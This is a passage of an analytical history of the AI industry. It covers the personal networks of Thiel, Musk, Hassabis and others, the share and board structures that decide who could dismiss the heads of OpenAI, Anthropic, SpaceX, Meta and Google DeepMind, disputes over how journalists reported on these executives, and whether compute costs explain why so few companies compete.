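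The argument is also stronger for long delays than for short ones. A company that is six months ahead can wait three months and still lead, and OpenAI remained among the strongest laboratories after its two-week pause. A company can also shift more of its work to safety without a waiver or a treaty. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026, and it could raise that share, though it would lose some speed. Compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety work needs more people than chips.

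## Who is tied to whom, and who can overrule each executive

Amodei could move more of Anthropic's computers to safety work tomorrow, but it is harder to say who could make him do it if he refused, or who could overrule Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg. Journalists usually look for the answer in personal connections, such as who introduced whom and who paid for what. Lawyers and investors look at votes and board seats, and often arrive at different people.

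### A small network from about 2014

A network consists of people and the ties between them. A tie here means any direct relationship that a source records, such as a friendship, an investment or a large donation. A broker connects people who have no direct tie to each other, and sociologists often measure this with a score called betweenness. To score one person, take every pair of other people and find the shortest chain of ties that links them. The person gets a point if he is on that chain. If several chains are equally short, he gets the fraction of them that run through him. In symbols, the score of a person v is

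B(v) = Σ σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

where the sum covers every pair s and t that does not include v, σ(s,t) is the number of shortest chains between s and t, and σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v.

Thiel, Musk, Hassabis, Page, Altman and Yudkowsky had nine ties among them. Thiel had put money into companies or funds run by Hassabis, Musk and Altman, and had donated to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky knew Hassabis and had introduced him to Thiel. Musk had invested in DeepMind, Hassabis's company, and Page had just bought it. Musk and Page were old friends, and Musk also had a tie to Altman.

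Six people form 15 pairs. Nine pairs have a direct tie, so nobody stands between them, and the points come from the other six.

| Pair | Who connects them, with all nine ties | Who connects them, without the Altman–Musk tie |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel and Page | Musk ½, Hassabis ½ | Musk ½, Hassabis ½ |
| Hassabis and Altman | Thiel ½, Musk ½ | Thiel 1 |
| Page and Altman | Musk 1 | Thiel 1, Musk ½, Hassabis ½ |
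| Page and Yudkowsky | Hassabis 1 | Hassabis 1 |
| Altman and Yudkowsky | Thiel 1 | Thiel 1 |
| Musk and Yudkowsky | Thiel ½, Hassabis ½ | Thiel ½, Hassabis ½ |
| Altman and Musk | Nobody (direct tie) | Thiel 1 |
| **Total** | **Thiel 2, Musk 2, Hassabis 2** | **Thiel 4.5, Hassabis 2.5, Musk 1** |

With all nine ties included, Thiel, Musk and Hassabis are equally central. Without the tie between Altman and Musk, Altman can reach the others only through Thiel, who then appears to be the most central. The shortest route from Page to Altman also becomes longer. It runs through either Musk or Hassabis and then through Thiel, so the Page–Altman pair adds two points in total to the centrality scores, because each route has two people in between.

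The tie between Altman and Musk is the doubtful one. Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 to propose an AI laboratory, which he likened to the Manhattan Project, and Metz and colleagues place their dinner with several researchers that summer. The two had probably met before the email, since few people would propose something so ambitious to a stranger. If a dated record from 2014 is required, the tie has to be left out.

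The same article doesn't mention that Thiel backed Altman's fund. A network drawn from it alone, including the 2015 dinner, would therefore link Altman to Musk but not to Thiel, and Musk would rank first. Musk and Page had also fallen out by late 2015, and removing their tie from the full set puts Hassabis first.

| Tie left out | Thiel | Musk | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Altman–Musk | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
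| Thiel–Altman | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Musk–Page | 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The scores swing this far because the network is small and symmetrical. Thiel, Musk and Hassabis all know one another, and each of the other three knows exactly two of them. Scores from a larger network would swing less, but the problem would remain, because a biographer who spends years on one man will find more of his ties than of anyone else's. The biographer therefore tends to make him look central, even without meaning to flatter him. Claims that Thiel or Musk stood at the centre of the AI race depend heavily on which dinners and payments people recorded.

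Betweenness also misses the most successful brokers. Yudkowsky scores zero in every version, although his introduction helped DeepMind find its first major investor. He may have been the only link between Thiel and Hassabis before that introduction, but afterward they no longer needed him to connect them.

The score also doesn't measure how easily someone could have found another route. After Musk left OpenAI, Altman ran into Satya Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, and Microsoft's first investment followed. Altman already knew Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board, had sold LinkedIn to Microsoft. No single go-between could have held up the deal, because Altman had several routes to Nadella.

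Page also scores zero in all four versions, yet his company ended up owning DeepMind. A broker can make introductions or pass on warnings but cannot give orders.

### How votes protect a chief executive

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive with more than half the shareholder votes is fairly safe, because he can replace directors who turn against him.

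Founders can get those votes without owning half the company. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet all have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by founders, while ordinary shares have one vote or none. Suppose a founder holds all the ten-vote shares, everyone else holds one-vote shares, and the founder's shares are a fraction s of the total. His share of the votes is

10s / (1 + 9s)

which passes one half once s is greater than 1/11. A founder can therefore control such a company with just over 9% of its shares.

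Investors have often accepted this arrangement. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control makes companies better, because founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes, and investors who want the shares badly enough will accept this.

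| Leader | Who could dismiss him, December 2026 | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Nearly the same people run both, and staff and investors reversed the last attempt |
| Amodei, Anthropic | A majority of the seven directors | The trust that is supposed to supervise Anthropic can freely choose only three |
| Musk, SpaceX | Holders of the ten-vote shares | He controls their vote |
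| Zuckerberg, Meta | Meta's board | He can replace the board |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | His reputation and the loyalty of researchers |

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's charity became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when OpenAI finished turning its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The Foundation received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so these percentages are probably lower now.

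The Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint directors and remove them at any time. Its 26% stake would not normally be enough, because the other shareholders could outvote it. Microsoft began with slightly more shares but has no such right over the board. The Foundation's stake mainly determines how much money it will have available to give away.

Altman is formally easier to dismiss than most of his rivals. He has no block of votes to protect him, and OpenAI's directors can remove him, as they did in 2023. If they refused, the OpenAI Foundation could replace them with people who would agree. But the two boards overlap almost completely. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's directors would have to decide that they themselves had failed to supervise Altman, and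 then replace themselves on the company's board.

The overlap between the two boards has some advantages. The directors who dismissed Altman had complained that they knew too little about the company, and a separate board that met a few times a year might know even less. But a director of the company must consider its shareholders' financial interests, while a director of the charity is supposed to put its mission first, so someone who sits on both boards has to represent both even when they conflict.

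Kolter chairs a safety committee that can block OpenAI's model releases, a power that does not depend on dismissing anyone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, also obtained safety commitments before allowing the restructuring, and could sue if OpenAI broke them. No one outside the Foundation can simply vote out its directors, because they choose their own successors.

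### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. It has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes, each a single share with no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by seven of the founders holds the Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

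Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they would generally be unable to affect any result "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, its largest business partners, have even less say. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but they hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. A Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share if its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Google can withhold money or computing from Anthropic, but it cannot use those shares to vote against Amodei.

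NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors. The Tech Portal says the trust elects four of the seven, which would be just enough. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated summary of a CTV News story, the trust elects only three directors by itself, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* supports HeadTopics' account, reporting that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

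If HeadTopics is right, the seventh director could decide whether Dario Amodei kept his job if the trustees wanted him out and the other founders wanted him to stay. Each side would have chosen three of the other directors, and neither could remove the seventh alone. The trust would need the committee's consent to replace that director, and the founders would need the trust's agreement.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the listing. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been vacant since May. Under the rules then, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore gave Amodei the deciding vote whenever the board split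 three to three, though probably not on his own dismissal.

The founders could also outvote one another. Any four of the seven decide how to cast the Class F votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario and Daniela Amodei, voting together, need two of the other five, who are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes, Lichtenberg explains. The decision would then fall to shareholders who normally have no power under this structure. With seven founders voting yes or no, a deadlock could happen only if someone abstained or left.

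Anthropic's founders will lose little control by giving away their wealth. Each founder's own shares have about 1.6% of the total votes, or about 11% for all seven, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If each gave away 80% of those shares, as they have pledged, their combined votes would fall to about 2%, but the Class F share would still have 50.1%. That share disappears only after the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

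After the Class F share disappears, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. According to KSL, companies once widely used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. A buyer who wins one annual election replaces only about a third of the board and must win another to gain a majority.

The founders may be able to overrule the trust even while they remain. Mowshowitz concludes from the share prospectus that they can do so together with employees, whose Class E shares vote only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the trust had described a similar mechanism that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust.

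Anthropic's trustees serve for one year and then elect their own successors, so without a way to overrule the trust by vote, nobody could correct it if it became foolish or corrupt. But the trust should matter most when the founders and staff are all excited about something dangerous, which is also when they would be most likely to vote together. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic could overrule the trust by voting.

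In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The four are serious people with little obvious reason to flatter Amodei, but none made his name in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance. The trust is probably better at protecting Anthropic from its investors than at protecting the public from the company's founders.

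Loops complained in early October that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a second agreement that might limit the trustees' choice of directors. These agreements could matter more than the trustees' backgrounds.

### Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta

Musk has firmer legal control of his company than anyone else in this history. He had 85% of SpaceX's votes before it went public (Fortune, 2026). After the offering he would still have more than 82%, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026), enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

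Holders of the ten-vote shares, called Class B, elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, according to the company's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its share prospectus. Only these holders can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* reports that he would control the Class B vote after the listing. Even if the directors concluded that he was unfit to run the company, they could not fire him as OpenAI's directors fired Altman.

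SpaceX now owns Musk's AI company, so he has more power over Grok than he asked for over OpenAI in 2017, when he promised that his control would shrink. Lenders, courts and the US government can still cause him problems without needing his votes.

Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes, according to the online broker Webull. His legal position is slightly weaker than Musk's, because Meta's board can dismiss its chief executive in the ordinary way. In practice, directors who tried would be defying the man who decides whether they keep their seats. Unlike Amodei, he does not have to persuade co-founders before he acts, and no trust or charity appoints directors without his approval.

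### Page, Brin and Hassabis

Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, according to the company's recent annual reports, though neither has a majority alone. Together they can replace the directors and, through them, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but if they disagree, the other shareholders decide. Neither man has used this power in a public fight over AI, so nobody outside the company knows how much Pichai adjusts his plans to avoid such a fight.

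Hassabis has no comparable protection. He is an employee of Alphabet, which its founders control, and any shares he owns give him a negligible part of the vote. Pichai or Alphabet's board could dismiss or reassign him without asking the shareholders. Project Mario, the attempt to give DeepMind its own board, might have protected him, but it failed. There is no sign that anyone forced him to give up daily control of Google DeepMind in August 2026, but if someone had, he would not have had the votes to stop them.

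Hassabis does have other means of influence, and Alphabet would be foolish to humiliate him. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and many of DeepMind's senior researchers have worked with him for over a decade. If he left, investors would probably offer him billions of dollars, although he could not take Alphabet's computers with him.

At Palantir, Thiel and two co-founders hold special Class F shares that can give them up to 49.999999% of the votes. Huang owns only a few per cent of Nvidia and Nadella a tiny fraction of Microsoft, and neither company gives its chief executive extra votes. Their boards could therefore dismiss them more easily than SpaceX's board could dismiss Musk. But Musk, Altman and Amodei all need the chips or data centres that Nvidia and Microsoft sell.

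## How the accounts were reported and where they are disputed

Most of what the public knows about these executives' private conversations comes from a few reporters, who had to decide whom to believe. Six of the main accounts differ widely in how much the people they describe cooperated.

| Account | Interviews | Access to the subject | Documents | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaacson on Musk | Musk and 130 others | Two years at his side | Emails from Musk | Few |
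| Hagey on Altman | More than 200 or 250 | Hours with Altman | Court filings, published emails | Some |
| Hao on OpenAI | About 260 people | OpenAI declined to cooperate | Correspondence, internal papers | Many |
| Mallaby on Hassabis | Hassabis, his circle, rivals and critics | More than thirty hours | Published research | Some |
| Farrow and Marantz on Altman | More than 100 people | More than a dozen conversations | Sutskever's memos, Amodei's notes | Many |
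| Roose on three companies | More than 150 | Insiders at all three | Unpublished company papers, research memos | Nearly all, by default |

The reported interview counts are inexact. Linden Tree Books credits Hagey with more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, while W. W. Norton gives the number as more than 200. Roose's website lists 150 for *AGI Chronicles*, while Adlibris advertises "hundreds". On a WNYC Studios programme, the New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, thought his reporters had spoken to Altman six times until Farrow corrected him.

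A large number of sources also doesn't guarantee independent evidence. Two people who witnessed an event are better evidence than fifty who heard about it later. Hagey's and Hao's books, which the law professor Tim Wu reviewed together, relied on similar sources, so when they agree they may be repeating the same people.

### What access buys

An access account is a book or article based largely on interviews granted by its subject. Isaacson negotiated unusually good terms for his book on Musk. He told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that nothing would be off-limits during his two years with Musk, and that Musk would have no control over the book. Musk agreed, and the book describes Musk's brutal treatment of colleagues. Isaacson also interviewed 130 other people, according to *Grandiose visions and arrested development* in The Conversation.

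Isaacson made a serious mistake by relying on Musk's version of events. He wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. He corrected this as the book went on sale in September 2023. Starlink had already been unavailable there, and the Ukrainians had asked Musk to enable it. In posts quoted by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, Isaacson said he had misunderstood "based on my conversations with Musk". His correction also relied on Musk, who "now says" that the policy of not providing service there was older than the attack. Isaacson's book is also the source for dating Musk's quarrel with Page to 2013, probably two years too early.

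Kennedy argues in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book* that the mistake would also limit the damage to Musk. That is plausible, because a powerful person can use one false accusation to cast doubt on the true ones.

Mallaby risks being too sympathetic to Hassabis. The science writer Brian Clegg, who liked Mallaby's book, calls him a "huge" fan of Hassabis and complains that a reader would think AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had got every protein exactly right. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", but his own chapters on Project Mario describe Hassabis spending years trying to win power over DeepMind from Google. Hassabis may well see his goal as Mallaby describes it, and he could have wanted that power for the sake of science.

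Access doesn't always produce a flattering book. Before publication, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books about it, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. He praised both authors for trying to get things right, while "some people are so intent on twisting things", according to CCStartup's repost of a Mashable interview with Hao. Hagey then published some of the most damaging evidence against Altman, including the remark he allegedly invented about McCauley.

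Altman did not name Hao, but she was the obvious target. She says OpenAI promised for months to cooperate and never did. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* reports that she spoke to OpenAI leaders and scientists anyway. Because OpenAI had already refused her, she had no access to lose by being critical, but she also had fewer chances to hear Altman's side before publishing.

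### Sources without names

Roose announced that all conversations for his book would by default be "on background and unattributed", so he could use what people told him without naming them. He had a practical reason. He wrote that the industry runs on self-deleting messages and house parties, and that nobody seemed to be writing anything down. Employees who had signed strict contracts would probably have told him little under their own names.

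Readers cannot tell whether a story about Altman comes from a neutral witness or from someone with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares, so they have to trust Roose's judgement of his sources.

Roose also prefers to explain large subjects through one person. In *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, Sun, his collaborator on the book, asked him whether this meant choosing unrepresentative cases. "Maybe," he answered, and he called it a risk of this kind of reporting, though he thought that moving people mattered more. For an earlier story about a man whom YouTube had drawn to the far right, he reduced the risk by obtaining the man's entire viewing history, because people misremember what they have watched, but nobody has a comparable record of what Altman said at a dinner.

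### Former colleagues, rivals and dossiers

Farrow and Marantz had the opposite problem from Isaacson, since many of their sources disliked their subject. Sutskever and Amodei, who wrote the most important documents, both run competitors of OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker article's description of these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Marantz said no single piece of evidence was decisive.

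A case built this way can be sound, but it tends to include weak evidence. Altman allegedly told colleagues that he had been a champion table-tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He says he was probably joking. Reporters who ask a hundred people about a man's honesty will collect many such stories, some of which would sound harmless if he had a better reputation. The strongest evidence is what someone wrote down at the time and a second person confirmed, such as the general counsel's message about GPT-4 Turbo.

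Some of the harshest judgements are hard to test. According to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He*, friends of Aaron Swartz, a programmer who was in Y Combinator's first group with Altman and died in 2013, recalled him warning that Altman could never be trusted. John Gruber, who writes the blog, knew Swartz and gives the warning considerable weight because he never knew him to lie. But the account also depends on the friends having remembered Swartz's words correctly for 13 years, and nobody can now ask him what he had seen.

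An unnamed Microsoft executive told the reporters there was a small chance that people would eventually remember Altman the way they remember two notorious fraudsters. Microsoft was then arguing with OpenAI over a $50 billion deal with Amazon, which Microsoft executives thought might conflict with their own contract. Officially, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI understood its obligations. Readers can learn very little from an anonymous insult by one side of a business dispute, though anonymity is useful when it lets a witness reveal a fact.

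Rivals also supplied unsolicited material. The New Yorker reported that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, were circulating dozens of pages of research on Altman that drew on extensive surveillance and included contact details for people close to Altman. Farrow said he had received nearly a dozen calls from government officials, investors and rivals pressing claims about Altman's private life. Musk declined an interview, but some of his intermediaries answered questions during fact-checking.

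Farrow and Marantz spent months investigating the most serious of these rumours and found no evidence for it, though many people in the industry had repeated it to them as common knowledge. Farrow thought such claims obscured the better-founded criticism of Altman. Isaacson's error did much the same harm to criticism of Musk.

The article mainly examined whether OpenAI's chief executive tells the truth. OpenAI soon cited the article's reporting on Musk's intermediaries in a letter to California and Delaware, according to Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating Attacks*. On its website, OpenAI says journalists have reported a smear campaign "headed by Elon and his intermediaries". This claim goes further than the passage Gizmodo reprints, which links the intermediaries to Musk without showing that he directed them.

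### Why Altman left Y Combinator

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, publicly objected to the New Yorker's account of how Altman left the company. The magazine reported that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham. It also reported that Graham and his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, had a frank conversation with Altman, and that Graham then told people Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. A Y Combinator blog post in May 2019 said Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". A later version said he had no formal position, and the sentence was then deleted. A regulatory filing still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he was not fired, did not resist leaving, and learned of the filing much later.

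Graham replied that partners' distrust had not led to Altman's removal, and that he was tired of reading false accounts of his actions. He pointed to a 2024 statement in which he said Altman had run Y Combinator and OpenAI together for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit company with Altman as its chief executive, Graham said, Livingston told Altman to choose between the two. Graham said they would have been equally happy if Altman had chosen Y Combinator.

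They also disagree about a quotation. The New Yorker reported that Graham had told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham remembers making a narrower remark after Altman resigned, when a partner told him that he and others had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had assured the founders of the opposite, and must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake, because no president likes to admit that the partners are unhappy.

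Part of the dispute is over the word "removed". Graham told the magazine that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply "moral pressure". Someone who leaves under such pressure has not been fired, but has not left entirely freely. The substantive disagreement is over whether Altman could have kept Y Combinator by giving up OpenAI.

Graham knows best what he would have accepted. But the reporters cite several founders and partners as well as documents from the time, and the repeated edits to the blog post fit a contested departure better than a simple choice between two jobs. Graham isn't neutral either, since Livingston was one of OpenAI's first named funders. Gruber observes that Graham keeps denying the removal without saying that Altman is honest. That is suggestive, though someone correcting one claim has no duty to vouch for Altman's character. Most likely the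 complaints made the founders more willing to insist that Altman choose between the jobs, and the one at OpenAI gave everyone a polite way to explain his departure.

The dispute matters beyond Y Combinator because Sutskever repeated the story of a forced exit, unchecked, in his 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors.

### A thousand times too much water

The clearest factual error in any of these books concerns a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In November 2025, Masley showed in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that this could not be right.

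Google's filing gave a figure of 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao divided this by the district's annual consumption, which a government document listed as about 5.1 million litres. That would have given each resident about 0.16 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, less than a small glass. The document's figures were really in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. With the right unit, the calculation becomes

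5.33 billion ÷ 5.10 billion ≈ 1.05

so the data centre could use slightly more water than the residents.

Hao (2025) published the correction that December, thanked Masley and took full responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. She also corrected her statement that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that figure for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Its forecast for evaporation was only about a tenth of that amount.

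Masley thinks even the corrected comparison is too high, because 169 litres a second was the permitted maximum. A Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used about a fifth of that limit, so he puts the Chilean data centre at 0.22 times the residents' consumption. Hao replies that researchers do not agree on what discount to apply, and that companies can later ask for more water, as Amazon did when it sought 48% more for three data centres in Spain. Her revised sentence accurately says the Chilean centre "could use" the higher amount, but it would be more informative if it also said that this was the permitted maximum.

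Masley's claim that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500 therefore combines a definite thousandfold error with a debatable estimate. His post also converts 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year instead of 1.39 billion, but this error makes little difference to his argument.

WIRED (2025) notes that Masley runs an effective altruism organisation, and Hao's book is scathing about that movement. That may have given him a motive to look for mistakes, but his arithmetic is right. He later praised Hao for engaging with him directly.

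The error went uncorrected for about six months and through almost 1,000 Amazon reviews, probably in part because it fit a chapter about companies plundering poor countries. It casts little doubt on Hao's reporting about OpenAI's boardroom, which rests on different evidence. Masley could find the error only because Hao had printed her calculation in the endnotes. Readers cannot check an unattributed conversation this way, so a book with fewer known errors is not necessarily more accurate.

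### Publishers with money at stake

Most of the publishers involved either sell material to AI companies or are suing them. Remnick disclosed on air that Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker and WIRED, has a deal with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, signed one in 2024, as did The Atlantic, where Roose now writes. The New York Times, his former employer, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, a few weeks after publishing its history of the AI race.

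These ties do not predict the coverage very well. The New Yorker gave 16,000 words to doubts about the head of a company that pays the magazine's owner, and Hagey works for the Journal. A conflict of interest could still keep an editor from commissioning some stories, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

Authors can have legal claims against the companies they write about. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Every writer in the table except Hao had published a book before those downloads, and so may qualify for a share. The sum is small for a bestselling author, but a writer who judges Amodei's character has reason to disclose it.

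### The people left out

In 2023 the New York Times published a history of the race and a list of 12 key figures behind modern AI, all of them men. Among those who objected was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the neural network for which Google paid Hinton's group $44 million. Women appear often in the later books, but usually as witnesses to what a man did. Murati ran much of OpenAI's daily work and supplied most of the evidence against Altman, yet none of the main accounts is about her.

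The workers who label data and filter out violent material are even harder to find. Hao interviewed some of them in Kenya, and she told Long Lead that they earn a couple of dollars an hour while AI researchers receive million-dollar pay packages. Her book is the exception among the six because she sought out people whom publicists would not offer for interviews.

Engineers get only slightly more attention. Sun mentions Alec Radford, who trained the first GPT when few others thought the idea mattered. He appears in the history of Amodei's departure mainly because two executives were fighting over who could work with him. Radford rarely speaks in public, and writers who depend on interviews give more space to people who do.

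The same habit keeps attention away from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. In January 2025, his company's cheap and capable model helped cause Nvidia to lose almost $600 billion in market value in one day. He has given only a few long interviews, mostly to Chinese media. Roose's three companies are American-owned, and none of the six accounts is about a Chinese founder, although American executives often cite competition with China as a reason to move quickly.

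## Whether personalities or money and computing power explain the concentration

Writers who rely on interviews tend to explain the AI race through the people they interviewed. Others point to the price of chips, or to beliefs about AGI that the executives share. The two groups are partly answering different questions, because why so few companies can build the most capable models may have little to do with why Altman, Amodei or Musk runs one of those companies.

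### Three characters, one need for chips

In VandeHei's summary, Roose portrays each man as having a main motive. Amodei fears catastrophe, and he used to give every new employee *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Altman can sell anything to anyone, but former colleagues say he tells different people different things, and his ultimate goal is unclear. Hassabis is a scientist who expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that built advanced AI, and to show it to the public only after it had solved big problems.

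The portraits explain some decisions well. Fear that reckless people will build dangerous AI is a reason to start a rival laboratory, and someone who wants to solve scientific problems first has little reason to rush to release a chatbot. The portraits are much worse at explaining where the companies ended up. If character decided how much compute each company has, Hassabis, who doubted the scaling laws, should have far less than Altman and Amodei, who bet on them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's growth, estimates the companies' compute in December 2025, measured in multiples of the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

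| Laboratory | Compute used (likely range), in millions of H100s | Where most of it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | Its own data centres |

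Hassabis was sceptical of scaling, but his laboratory had about as much money and computing power as OpenAI and may have had more. He did not have to believe in scaling early, because his employer, Google, could afford to catch up. Faith in scaling probably gave Altman and Amodei a very valuable head start of a few years, but it did not keep Google out of the race.

Farrow and Marantz's question of whether anyone can trust Altman has a similar limit, because an honest successor would face the same computing costs. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

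Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess*, a review of Hao's book, treats OpenAI's feuds and firings as "a corporate tech story as old as time". Fast-growing companies are often chaotic, and their founders often fall out. But the harm from a chaotic boss usually falls mainly on staff and shareholders, whereas OpenAI's founders thought their project might make one person a dictator. If they were even partly right, office politics at OpenAI deserve more attention than they would at most companies.

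### Hao's empires

Hao blames a way of doing business more than any one man. She compares OpenAI to the European colonial empires. She says the company takes data, labour, land and water, often from people with little power to refuse, and justifies this with a mission to benefit all of humanity.

Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, finds Karen Hao most convincing when she reports from outside San Francisco. In Nairobi she met Mophat Okinyi, who worked for a contractor that helped OpenAI build a filter for harmful text. He had to review 15,000 passages of sexual content a month, some of them describing the rape of children, for less than $13 a day. He became depressed, and his wife left him. In Uruguay, a scholar named Daniel Pena had to sue the environment ministry to learn how much water a proposed Google data centre would use, and he won in 2023.

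Deck has two reservations. Hao often leaves her argument about empire to return to boardroom intrigue, and she spends little time on earlier companies that grew in much the same way. The second is more serious, because Facebook and Google were chasing users around the world, and neglecting the safety of those in poorer countries, long before ChatGPT. If Silicon Valley has behaved like this for 20 years, neither Altman nor AGI can be the main cause. Deck argues that OpenAI's expansion resembles theirs but that its methods and the harm it does are distinct.

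Cheap labour also explains little about why so few companies compete. Ten thousand people working 300 days a year at $13 a day would cost $39 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. Paying them ten times as much would still cost less than a hundredth of that spending, which makes Okinyi's treatment harder to excuse.

OpenAI's stated mission does more to explain the concentration. The company stopped publishing many details of how it built its models, and its leaders said they did this for humanity's safety, not to protect trade secrets. Whatever their reasons, secrecy made the models harder to copy. An empire with an army could ignore a court in Montevideo, but Google needs permits. Hao would probably answer that a permit means little when a poor country badly wants the investment. She has a point, but the need for permits still makes the comparison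 between AI companies and empires looser than her title, *Empire of AI*, suggests.

### Who owns the chips

The simplest explanation for the small number of companies is cost. AI companies and their suppliers were on course to invest nearly $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres by 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Few companies or states can spend $100 billion a year on anything, and even OpenAI's spending, at $50 billion, is half that.

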